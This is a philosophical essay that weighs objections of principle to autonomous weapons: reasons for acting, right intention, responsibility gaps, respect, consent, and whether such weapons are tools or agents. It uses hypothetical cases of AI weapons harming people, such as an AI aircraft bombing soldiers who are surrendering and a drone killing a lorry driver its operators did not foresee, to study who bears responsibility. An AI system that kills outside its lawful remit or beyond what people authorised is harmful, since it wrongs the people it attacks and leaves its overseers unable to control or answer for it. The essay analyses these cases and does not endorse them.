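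Having beliefs may not require consciousness. You still believe that Paris is in France while you are asleep, so you can have a belief without being conscious of it. One could reply that only a creature that is sometimes conscious has beliefs. But many philosophers think a belief is defined by what it does, such as guiding action and changing with the evidence, and the robot's estimate might do that. Sparrow assumed in 2007 that intelligent machines would have beliefs, desires and values, at least in a loose sense. Purves and colleagues explicitly disagree with him.

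On the other account, you act for a reason only if you take it to be a reason. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard, Warren Quinn and Christine Korsgaard have defended versions of this view. The soldier has to regard the danger to the medic as something that counts in favour of shooting. T. M. Scanlon thinks this consists in having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. Mark Schroeder thinks the consideration has to strike you in a certain way, so that you find yourself thinking about it when you think about the act. Purves and colleagues say that AI can do neither. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without regarding it as a reason to wake the family.

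A language model is a harder case than a smoke alarm, because it can write that a man is wounded, and that this counts against shooting him, before it gives its answer. If writing this is a kind of thinking, the model may come close to meeting Schroeder's condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to make the same distinctions as a soldier and respond appropriately when people blamed it. Such a robot would do at least some of what we expect of someone who acts for reasons.

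But the objection requires only that machines lack moral reasons, not that they have no reasons at all. We say that a chess program gave up its queen to force checkmate, and perhaps that really was its reason. Similarly, the robot might spare a prisoner because a rule forbids shooting prisoners, without any grasp of why his life matters. This version of the objection is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory of belief.

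### The racist and the sociopath

A racist would like to kill everyone of an ethnicity he hates, but he knows he wouldn't get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighbouring country, where most people belong to that ethnicity, invades his own. He joins the army and kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, without breaking the rules of distinction and proportionality. His side has a just cause, and he kills only people whom a decent soldier might also have killed. If it still seems wrong to send him when a decent soldier is available, it must be because of his reasons for killing.

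The racist's case suggests that reasons can matter even when someone's conduct is faultless. But it doesn't tell us much about machines, because the racist acts for terrible reasons, while a robot supposedly acts for none.

The sociopathic soldier is closer to the robot than the racist soldier is. He is completely unmoved by the harm he does to other people. He gets no pleasure from it, but he doesn't treat harm to someone as a reason against an act. His country is also defending itself against an invader, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He obeys the same two rules as the racist and is very effective because killing doesn't trouble him. This case removes the hatred and leaves only the lack of moral reasons. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about sending him, and think that if we are, we should be uneasy about autonomous weapons too.

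They compare this unease to Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism. In Williams's example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one himself. Utilitarians say that Jim should shoot. Williams thought they were probably right, but it bothered him that they treated the answer as obvious. The sociopath would find the choice just as easy, and he seems to have missed something even if he does what is best.

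Purves and colleagues' argument doesn't require soldiers to suffer psychologically when they use lethal force. They even accept that sending sociopaths or machines might have a moral benefit, since hard choices wouldn't damage them psychologically, though they don't think this makes either preferable to ordinary soldiers. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the claim that using lethal force requires such suffering, along with other critiques that object to the weapons because they aren't human.

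The sociopath also differs from a robot in ways that might explain our unease about him. First, he seems dangerous. We are told to assume that he follows the rules, but it's hard to trust a man who doesn't care about anyone, and hard to forget that he will come home after the war. Second, he lacks something people should have. We expect human beings to care whether they hurt each other, so we call him callous. We don't expect this of a robot, so its indifference may not be callous.

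We could try to remove these differences by imagining an army that gives normal soldiers a perfectly safe drug to suppress their moral feelings during each patrol. The soldiers still follow the rules. Many people would object to this too, but perhaps because of what the army was doing to its soldiers. It's difficult to imagine a person who lacks moral reasons without introducing something else to object to.

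### Does right intention apply to soldiers?

Purves and colleagues can also appeal to just war theory, which has long required anyone who goes to war to have a right intention. A government may fight off an invader to restore peace, but it may not use the invasion as an excuse to seize a province it has always wanted. This requirement applies to the decision to go to war, which autonomous weapons don't make. It would count against them only if it also applied to individual soldiers.

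Some of the most important writers on just war cared about what soldiers intended. In the early fifth century, Augustine told Boniface, a Roman commander in North Africa, that he should kill enemies in battle out of necessity, not because he wanted to, and that he owed mercy to captives. Aquinas later made right intention one of his three conditions for a just war, and quoted Augustine in support. Skerker and colleagues quote the scholar Gregory Reichberg, who says Aquinas was mainly concerned with "the inner dispositions that should guide our conduct in war". They find the same concern in Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that hostility towards a person must be a response to something about that person. On his view, a soldier may shoot an enemy who is attacking him, but may not kill the enemy's children to break his morale.

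These sources support the objection less than they seem to. Augustine warned soldiers mostly against bad motives, such as cruelty and the desire for revenge, and a machine has no such motives. The objection depends on a stronger demand, that attackers have good motives. Nagel comes closer to this demand, because he thought an attack should express an attitude towards the person attacked. But someone could accept his ban on killing the soldier's children and still think it is enough that the target really is a threat, whether or not the attacker cares.

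Skerker and colleagues also mention the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to aim to kill civilians than to foresee their deaths as a side effect of destroying, say, an ammunition depot. The doctrine concerns what the attacker is trying to do, so a pilot who aims only at the depot can satisfy it even if he enjoys dropping bombs.

Dombrovszki denies that soldiers need the right intention. He argues that an army's chain of command makes commanders responsible instead of their soldiers, so it is plausibly enough for commanders to have the right intention when they give orders. (He isn't quite consistent, because early in the article he says that soldiers must have it too, though he calls the rule debatable.) But soldiers can also be responsible. Courts have often punished them for obeying plainly criminal orders.

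Purves and colleagues answer a similar objection, that soldiers act only in an official capacity, by comparing soldiers with police. If an officer arrests a guilty man because she dislikes his race, her motive affects what we think of the arrest, even though making arrests is her job. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy. The state has endorsed these soldiers' motives, so nobody can dismiss them as private.

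The law of armed conflict has no rule about right intention, and some people have defended the omission on the grounds that intentions are hard to know. That is a good reason for courts to focus on what people did, but it doesn't make motives morally irrelevant. It seems plausible that soldiers shouldn't kill out of hatred, but less clear that a killing needs a good motive as well as a lawful target.

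### A machine has no bad reasons either

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the original objection, conceded in 2020 that it "cuts both ways". A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. They added that the objection depends on why most soldiers kill. If most kill from evil motives, anyone worried about bad motives should welcome the machines.

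A critic can answer that acting without moral reasons is still bad, as the example of the sociopath is supposed to show. But it seems less bad than acting from hatred. If an army had to send either the racist or the sociopath, and both would follow the rules, most of us would probably prefer the sociopath. So by the objection's own standard, a robot would be better than some soldiers.

Another possible answer is that the machines may affect their users' reasons. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who warned in the early atomic age that we could be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects we can't imagine. A general who sends out a thousand robots may hate nobody and never think about the people they will kill. The robots' lack of hatred doesn't excuse his thoughtlessness. But a general can be just as thoughtless about long-range missiles, and a conscientious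 one could make himself think about the people in the town before sending the robots.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that regular troops are likely to act for the right reason but aren't guaranteed to, so it is morally better to deploy a weapon that can't act for the wrong one. If we consider only reasons for acting, we should not prefer human troops unless they are ideal soldiers. Even then, Young adds, the weapons' potential to preserve human life may be a further argument for them.

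The survey of American troops in Iraq gives us reason to doubt that real soldiers are ideal, but it didn't cover their reasons for firing. Soldiers in a gunfight may often shoot out of fear, habit or loyalty to their friends. These motives aren't what makes a killing right, but they aren't evil either.

Whether Young is right depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose a platoon kills a hundred enemy soldiers, eighty for the right reasons and twenty out of hatred, while a robot would kill the same hundred for no reason. Suppose also that a killing for no reason scores zero and a killing for the right reasons scores one point. If each killing out of hatred scores −1, the platoon's total is 80 − 20 = 60, which is better than the robot's zero. If each scores −5, the platoon's total is 80 − 100 = −20, which is worse. So the fact that soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons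 favours the weapon only if those reasons are sufficiently worse than none.

A better answer to Young is to refuse to add up motives like this. If an army's duty is to avoid handing decisions about killing to something that can't make them properly, it can fulfil that duty by sending people who are capable of deciding well and by training and disciplining them. A soldier who then kills out of hatred has failed in his own duty, but the army may still have fulfilled its duty. Purves and colleagues make a similar point about real sociopaths. It is regrettable that armies can't always screen them out, but that is very different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. The answer to Young is less convincing if the army knows that a particular platoon hates the people in the town.

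Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and concludes that this wouldn't justify preferring human troops, even ideal ones. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, similarly observes that machines "inherit their goals from us". The killing would then still be done for reasons, namely the commander's.

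This works well for simple cases. If you order flowers to cheer Mary up and a machine delivers them, you have been generous, and it doesn't matter that the machine hasn't. But suppose you set up a program to send flowers to any friend who seems sad, and it sends some to Mary while you are on holiday. You were kind to set it up, but you had no particular reason to send flowers to her. Likewise, the commander knows why he wants the town cleared, but he may know nothing about the man the robot finds in a cellar.

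### Indifference by design

Dombrovszki calls the likeness between a robot and a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". In his view, armies want machines that are good at a narrow task and have no moral sense, so that they will follow directions precisely. He also argues that the objection would count against driverless cars.

That explains why armies would build such machines, but it doesn't show that they should. Human soldiers who never hesitate might also be useful to an army. If it recruited sociopaths for that purpose, we would probably think worse of it than of an army that let a few in by mistake. Engineers intend the robot's indifference, so it is a matter of policy, like the state's decision to deploy racists.

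But Dombrovszki's reply has a stronger form. A human soldier needs a conscience partly because he has moral decisions to make. If people have already made those decisions and the machine only carries them out, its lack of a moral sense may be no more of a defect than a scalpel's. This is convincing for the submarine hunt, but less so for the robot in the town. Even if we assume that the robot judges correctly, it must still decide for itself whether a shot through a wall would put too many neighbours at risk.

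### Is the argument unsound?

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that we have very good reason to think the objection either has a false premise or doesn't support its conclusion. As Simpson states it, the conclusion is that deploying these weapons would be morally impermissible even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do. That is hard to accept, because an army would then have to send a platoon of decent soldiers into the town even if they would kill many more civilians than the robot would.

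Purves and colleagues claim only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, one that other reasons could outweigh. They accept that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be, in that respect, a moral improvement on one that blows up whoever steps on it. But they think the new mine would face a serious objection that the old one doesn't, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. This position is consistent, but a mother whose child was spared because the new mine could choose might find it odd to count that ability against the mine at all.

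Testing the weaker claim requires a case in which only the reasons differ. Suppose an army can use either the robot or an identical machine that a decent operator controls from a safe distance. She would choose the same targets with the same results, but for the right reasons. The objection survives if her reasons for acting are any reason to prefer her. Many people would prefer her, but perhaps because she could answer for what she did, which is a different objection.

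A defender of the weapons could also distinguish between doing the right thing and deserving credit for it. Mill said someone who saves a drowning person does what is right even if he only hopes for a reward. Julia Markovits calls an act morally worthy if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and Purves and colleagues say her account fits their objection. Nothing the robot does would be morally worthy in Markovits's sense, but it might not do anything wrong either. Michael Slote disagrees with Mill and thinks an act is right only if it has a virtuous motive. Even if Slote is correct, it doesn't follow that using the robot is wrong, since we may use guard dogs, which have no virtuous motives either.

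Even if we should prefer the operator when the results are the same, it doesn't follow that our reason for preferring her is as strong as Purves and colleagues claim. Suppose she reacts slightly more slowly than the robot and would kill one civilian it would spare. Anyone who would still choose her because of her reasons must think that acting for the right reasons is worth an innocent person's life.

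## Do responsibility, respect and consent give stronger objections?

Someone who prefers a human operator to an equally accurate robot may not care much about the operator's reasons for firing. They may want a person who can answer for each death, or think that only a person may decide to kill another person. These objections don't depend on the claim that moral judgment can't be written as rules. Even if a robot had a complete and correct set of moral rules, we might be unable to blame it, or soldiers might not have agreed to be shot by it.

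### Who answers for a war crime?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. In one of his examples, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. It has reasons for doing so, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face charges.

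Sparrow considers whether we could blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they designed it to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander sent the weapon, but it chose the target itself, and we don't normally blame an officer when a subordinate disobeys her. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's warning that blaming commanders would make them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". As for the machine, Sparrow thinks we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. A machine that could suffer would probably be a full moral agent, so there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

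Following the philosopher Andreas Matthias, writers on this subject speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrongful death and we can't fairly hold anybody responsible. A gap alone isn't enough for an objection, since lightning also kills people without anyone being to blame. Sparrow adds the premise that in war we may kill our enemies only if someone can be responsible for each death. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) quotes him as saying that the least we owe our enemies is that "someone should accept responsibility after their deaths".

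In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993, for example, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents couldn't have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for us to blame their commanders and too immature to be blamed themselves. But Simpson and Müller think it is obvious whom to blame when the children are soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted and armed children. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, if you let a learner drive your car alone, you can't excuse yourself by saying that he was nearly good enough to pass his test.

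Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes much the same reply. The commander can't know what the robot will do at a given moment, but she knows it may do something unforeseen and chooses to expose people to that risk. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that we can determine who is responsible by looking at the military chain of command. Leveringhaus adds that a state can answer for what its forces do even when nobody ordered it. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage, the United States paid compensation to the people affected.

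These replies work well when a commander was reckless. They are less convincing if the army tested the robot honestly, had every reason to think it would spare people who surrender, and sent it somewhere suitable. The robot might still bomb the column, and although the state could pay the families, it would be hard to say that anybody had done wrong.

### From blame to risk

Simpson and Müller agree that there could be deaths like this, for which nobody is to blame. They deny that this makes the weapons impermissible, because we accept such deaths when bridges collapse. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and building it to survive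 such a flood would have used up money that people needed more for other things.

Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Suppose the right tolerance level for a robot allowed it to attack one civilian for every hundred enemy fighters. That civilian's death would still be tragic and would infringe one of her rights, but the engineers and officers who had kept to the tolerance level would not be blameworthy. So the main question, for Simpson and Müller, is whether the tolerance level may allow any such deaths.

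One possible objection is that an army with robots protects its own soldiers while foreign civilians, who never agreed to this, bear the risk of the robots' mistakes. Simpson and Müller can't reply just that fewer people would die, because they don't think that saving more lives always justifies putting someone at risk. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and add a policy of their own.

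| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and cut it to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths saves more lives than the one with 20, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and they could reasonably object. The policy with 10 expected deaths also treats people unequally, but it makes everyone safer, so nobody has the same complaint.

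Simpson and Müller think robots could be like the policy that makes everyone safer. Soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and civilians in the war zone would face less than they would from human troops. Simpson and Müller therefore require that robots put civilians at less risk than a human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They expect some robots to meet both conditions, most obviously where there are few civilians.

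This seems a better way to judge a robot than asking whom we could put on trial. But lowering the average risk to civilians isn't enough. Suppose the robots never shot anyone in anger but sometimes mistook a farmer's hoe for a rifle. Civilians as a whole might be safer while farmers were in more danger, and the million people in the table have the same complaint. If a risk has to be acceptable to each person who faces it, as Simpson and Müller believe, the robots would have to make farmers safer too. The comparison also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. Simpson and Müller concede that such weapons may make governments too willing to fight. A villager whose country would otherwise have been at peace would then be in more danger, even if the robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers would have.

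The objection that nobody would answer for a robot's crimes is contingent, because it depends on the robot making mistakes. A robot that never made one would cause no wrongful deaths to answer for. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had made this point before, find it mysterious why a lack of accountability for mistakes should matter if the robot never makes any.

But Sparrow's premise covers every death, including those of enemy soldiers whom the robot was right to attack. This version of the objection applies even to a robot that makes no mistakes, but it is harder to defend. Leveringhaus points out that, according to one tradition in moral philosophy, whether it is permissible to kill someone depends mainly on facts about him, such as whether he is responsible for an unjust threat, so it may not matter whether anyone can answer for the killing. The officer who sent the robot can also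 accept responsibility for its lawful attacks and explain why she ordered them. She may not be able to explain why the robot shot one man and not the man next to him. Whether she owes anyone that explanation depends on what respect for a person requires when killing him.

### Killing as a relation between persons

Nagel held that hostility must respond to something about the person attacked. In his 2016 article, Sparrow argues that if this is right, hostility requires a relation between persons, even between enemies. On his view, before a soldier attacks someone, she has to acknowledge that he might have a right not to be attacked, and see that, as a combatant, he doesn't have that right. If a robot chooses the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die, and Sparrow finds this profoundly disrespectful.

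Sparrow admits that this argument, in its strongest form, treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the means an officer uses to kill, the relation is between her and the people she sends it to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow suggests that a robot might have enough agency to come between the officer's intention and the death. But he suspects that this requires a richer kind of autonomy than he has assumed, and he thinks some of the weapons now being designed will have no agency at all.

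Giving the robot more agency wouldn't necessarily help the argument because, as Skerker and colleagues point out, a robot that was a full moral agent could acknowledge for itself why its target was liable to attack. So the argument applies only to a robot that is enough of an agent to count as the killer, but not enough to respect anybody. They also think Sparrow may have misread Nagel, who was mainly concerned with why someone becomes a target. On that reading, we respect someone if we attack them for something they chose, such as becoming a combatant, and not for their ethnicity or for being in a certain area. A robot that attacked only armed personnel could meet that requirement.

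Other critics say that letting a machine decide who lives and who dies violates human dignity. Leveringhaus replies that the person who programs the robot to attack enemy combatants has already decided that enemy combatants will die. The robot chooses only which ones. In war, who dies is often a matter of luck. When a soldier fires a mortar at an enemy position, we may never know why it killed one man and not another, except that he was in the wrong place. If the mortar doesn't violate the dead man's dignity, it is hard to see why the robot does. One could object that the robot selects him, whereas the mortar kills him by chance. But the robot selects him because he is a combatant, which is at least a better reason for his death than where he was standing.

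### Can an insult be a matter of convention?

Sparrow's fallback argument doesn't require the robot to be the killer. He says that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, and that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, an officer who sends a robot insults the people she sends it to kill, whatever she privately thinks of them. He compares this to mutilating a corpse. Societies disagree about what counts as mutilation, but it is still wrong to do what your own society regards as mutilation.

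Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while a robot need not. Mutilating a corpse is a good counterexample, because it is wrong even though the dead feel nothing.

Simpson and Müller's objection is more serious. They expect people to get used to robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Artillery kills many people whom the gunners can't see, and only someone with a romantic view of medieval chivalry would now call it disrespectful. They note that Nagel himself said punching someone in the mouth is an insult, and not just an injury, "in our culture".

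Opinion can also turn against a weapon. Sparrow mentions that many people once thought chemical weapons legitimate. So we can't tell from history whether people will accept robots that kill, and the fact that they might do so later doesn't make it respectful to use the robots now. But if people did come to accept them, this objection would lapse even if the robots were no better at fighting, so it would be an objection of principle without being permanent.

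A greater weakness is that conventions may differ between the two sides. An army that uses robots for everything may mean no insult by sending them to fight, while the people in the town feel hunted like animals. Sparrow relies on a shared social understanding, which the two sides might not have. Even if both agree that using robots is an insult, someone has to weigh the insult against the lives at stake. A wounded soldier might well prefer an insulting robot that recognised he was wounded and spared him to a frightened recruit who would have shot him.

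### Authority and the chance to refuse

The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that we can't hand the authority to kill to an automated process. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks nobody can automate how morally rich laws are applied, because such laws are designed for people to interpret. The right to due process, for example, is essentially a right to question whether a rule is appropriate in your case, and to appeal to another human being's understanding.

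An army passes authority down from generals to privates. Each of them is a person who can take on the duty that comes with that authority, and whoever gives an order has to supervise those who carry it out. A robot can't take on a duty, so someone who shares Asaro's view will say that authority to kill can't pass beyond the last human in the chain, even if the robot would make fewer mistakes than that person.

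The comparison with due process is weak, because an enemy soldier has never had a right to a hearing. A man in a sniper's sights can't question the rules or appeal to her understanding. The sniper can, however, look at him and consider whether to shoot, and perhaps we owe him that much. But gunners often don't consider their targets individually. If the law of armed conflict allows that, we need a further reason to say that every killing requires a separate human decision.

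Critics can still argue that we should keep human decisions where we can. If a machine is better than people at telling a rifle from an umbrella, it can advise a soldier and let her decide whether to shoot. This would be slower but would preserve much of the machine's accuracy. So the argument gives some reason to keep a human in the loop when there is time, but it doesn't show that an army must always have one.

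Leveringhaus bases his own objection to autonomous weapons on the fact that a person may decide not to shoot. Soldiers have often failed to fire at the enemy even under orders, and he thinks human agency consists in being able to refuse. A robot will attack once it has selected its target, so if no human is present when it fires, nobody can revise the decision to kill.

Leveringhaus objects to this even when the target is a combatant, who has no right to be spared, because rights aren't the whole of morality. Killing someone is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, especially in war, where a man who has done nothing except be in the wrong place may be a legitimate target. A soldier who sees him shaving or writing a letter may feel pity and let him live. Leveringhaus accepts that much of modern warfare already leaves little room for such mercy, but even the pilot of a high-altitude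 bomber has to decide whether to press the button.

Programmers could build in some mercy, such as an instruction to spare anyone who looked very young. But they would have to decide this beforehand, and nobody would be looking at a particular man and changing their mind. The freedom to disobey also lets soldiers do terrible things. Bales wasn't following orders either, so we have to count the people soldiers kill out of rage as well as those they spare out of pity.

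Leveringhaus says that replacing human agency with artificial agency involves some loss. He accepts that large enough humanitarian gains could justify it, but says that defenders of the weapons have to show those gains. It is unclear how much of the loss would remain if the robot performed perfectly. If it achieved its aim while killing as few enemy soldiers as possible, it would already have spared many of the people whom pity might have saved. The only thing lost would be the possibility of somebody choosing to spare the rest.

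### What soldiers give up

Skerker and colleagues think that the other objections of principle go wrong in various ways but point towards a better one. They start from the question of why soldiers may kill each other at all, when ordinarily everyone has a right not to be killed. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, abroad as well as at home. This is why a foreign police officer doesn't wrong a tourist by making her obey his lawful orders.
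2. In war, soldiers on each side fulfil this duty by giving up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who obey the rules. Each side thereby gains a permission to target the other.
3. Only someone who can bear duties can hold such a permission.
4. A robot can't bear duties, because it can't appreciate the value of a life.
5. A soldier's permission doesn't allow her to pass the task to something that couldn't hold the permission itself.
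6. So anyone who uses an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers violates their right not to be targeted.

No soldier signs such an agreement. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model soldiers as having made one by enlisting, and they set aside the harder case of conscripts. They don't expect to convince philosophers who deny that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. They mainly want to explain why so many people find these weapons grotesque, although one of them admits he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

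The argument has an advantage over the objection from right reasons, because it requires only that the attacker can act for moral reasons, not that he does. A soldier who kills out of hatred can still bear duties, so the argument doesn't depend on how many soldiers have bad motives. But it strangely implies that a racist soldier who follows the rules doesn't violate his victim's right, while the owner of a robot that follows them just as well, and without hatred, does.

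A soldier can't give a permission to a rifle any more than to a robot, so Skerker and colleagues have to explain why rifles are acceptable. They answer that the soldier who fires a rifle does the targeting. The same is true of a missile, however far it flies. An autonomous weapon does its own targeting, so in their view the deploying officer's own permission doesn't cover what it does.

A referee challenged Skerker and colleagues with a dilemma. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it isn't an agent, and the officer is using it to kill, as with a rifle. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must have the understanding that makes someone a moral agent, and then soldiers could give it permission. Skerker and colleagues concede the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated weapon might follow the rules as well as a soldier does without understanding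 why they matter, because it sees better and reacts faster.

This reply seems right about understanding, but it doesn't show that the weapon targets people in a sense that requires permission. A landslide doesn't need permission to kill anyone, because it can't have duties. If the robot can't have duties either, it doesn't need permission, and we should ask instead whether the officer has permission. (The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further and denies that the weapon makes any decisions.) Their concession also means that the objection applies to a robot that can recognise surrender but not to a crude weapon that attacks whatever gives off the right signal.

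So the argument depends on the claim that the officer may not pass on the task. Skerker and colleagues support it with examples from civilian life. If you let your accountant see your financial records, he may not send them to another firm. A business executive may not let his seven-year-old daughter negotiate for him. But the accountant may presumably run your records through a computer program, although a program can't bear a duty of confidentiality. Sending them to another firm is a problem because people there would see them. And an executive may let a program bid for him in an auction, up to a limit he has set. We object to his daughter negotiating because she would probably get a bad deal, not because she can't bear duties. These cases suggest that whether you may pass on a task depends on what the other person has reason to care about.

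We can then ask whether soldiers would agree to autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers can be modelled as giving up their right partly because the rules benefit them too, by letting them do their jobs and sparing them needless violence. If robots recognised surrender more reliably than frightened recruits do, a soldier choosing rules for both sides would have a good reason to allow them. He might still insist that only someone who knows what a life is worth may kill him, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to establish, and soldiers might disagree about it. If an actual treaty between two countries banned the weapons, a soldier would have a much clearer complaint against an officer who used one.

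### If the machine understood

The consent argument depends completely on machines lacking moral understanding. A robot that understood what a life is worth could bear duties, so soldiers could give it permission to fight them. The strong form of Sparrow's argument about respect would no longer apply either, because the robot could stand in the right relation to its target. His argument about responsibility would also no longer apply if we could punish the robot as well, though he would ask why we were sending such a creature to war.

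Asaro's argument might still hold, depending on whether authority to kill requires a human being or only someone who can understand and take responsibility for the decision. If it requires a human being, he would have to explain what is special about humans apart from these abilities.

The other two objections depend less on whether the machine understands what it is doing. People might still feel that an enemy who sent robots was treating them like vermin, even if the robots understood fully. And a robot could understand what it was doing but be unable to refuse an order. Leveringhaus could object to that robot as much as to one that understood nothing, although he would still let an army use it if it saved enough lives.

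## Who decides when an autonomous weapon kills, and do the objections prove too much?

Many of the objections of principle assume that the weapon chooses whom to kill, because otherwise it would be like a rifle, but that it has no moral reasons for its choice and bears no responsibility for it. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that this description of the weapon is incoherent. He directs this criticism at Sparrow's argument about responsibility and at both arguments by Purves and colleagues, about codifiability and about acting for the right reasons.

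### A tool or an agent

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates the challenge roughly like this:

1. Either an autonomous weapon is a genuine decision-maker or it isn't.
2. If it is, it is responsible for its own decisions about targets, and it also has rights, or at least interests that we ought to consider.
3. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, built and used it.
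4. So there is no responsibility gap.

Robillard thinks these weapons are tools. He doubts that any computer program will ever be conscious, and says that appealing to deep neural networks explains consciousness no better than magic does. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because if the weapon is a genuine agent, we can hold it responsible, though we may also wrong it by making it fight for us.

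Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, compares the weapon to a social institution. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether people put a decision procedure into software or into "an office building full of workers". Suppose a hundred clerks follow a manual for turning radar reports into orders to fire. We would ask who wrote the manual, who approved it and who put it into use, rather than say that the manual decides whom to kill. Robillard thinks we should ask the same questions about a program.

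The office differs from the program in at least one way, because a clerk who notices that the coordinates are those of a hospital can refuse to continue. Someone who shares Leveringhaus's view that human agency consists in being able to refuse will think this matters. But it shows only that an army loses something when it replaces the clerks, not that the program makes decisions.

Robillard also worries that, in practice, designers and officers who believe in a mysterious gap between themselves and what the weapon does may not feel responsible for it and may take less care.

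### A choice nobody foresaw

The dilemma is hardest to apply to a weapon that learns. Suppose an army trains a drone on thousands of recordings to recognise mobile missile launchers, and in tests it is right 998 times out of 1,000. The army sends it over farmland, where it attacks a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver. Nobody wrote a rule about lorries with pipes, and nobody could have predicted that the drone would attack this one.

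On Robillard's view, we should ask what the people involved knew or should have known. They couldn't foresee this mistake, but they knew the drone would make about two mistakes in every 1,000 attempts. If they didn't check whether lorries used that road, they may be to blame. If they took every reasonable precaution, the driver's death was a genuine accident, like one caused by a shell with a hidden fault. Simpson and Müller would say much the same about a drone that met its tolerance level.

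Robillard hasn't shown that someone is responsible for every death. He writes that responsibility must fall on people "with no moral remainder left over", but he also accepts that nobody is responsible for a genuine accident. He is really claiming that such gaps in responsibility are harmless and that other weapons have them too. Sparrow also allows for accidents. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. The drone may not be such a weapon, since its errors are quite predictable in aggregate, even though each one is a surprise.

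In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) explains how a commander can be responsible for a choice that she neither made nor foresaw. On his account, she controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen whenever she gave a certain order and wouldn't happen if she didn't. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to a road, where it attacks a lorry. She controls whether anyone on the road faces the risk of attack, but not whether the drone attacks that lorry, because in slightly different light it might have ignored the lorry.

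Himmelreich compares the drone's commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but he is plainly responsible. Because the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and one ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk. The commander owes the driver's family at least such an explanation. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that some human is almost always obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

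Finding that person may be difficult. A reader of Robillard's blog post replied that a long line of people each contribute a little to a learning weapon, so there may be a practical gap even if there isn't a metaphysical one. In a 2025 article, Robillard concedes that assigning responsibility will be complicated and imprecise, and suggests borrowing from strict liability law, under which a drug company, for example, may have to pay for harm its products cause even if it wasn't at fault. This would settle who compensates the driver's family, but not whether anyone had wronged them.

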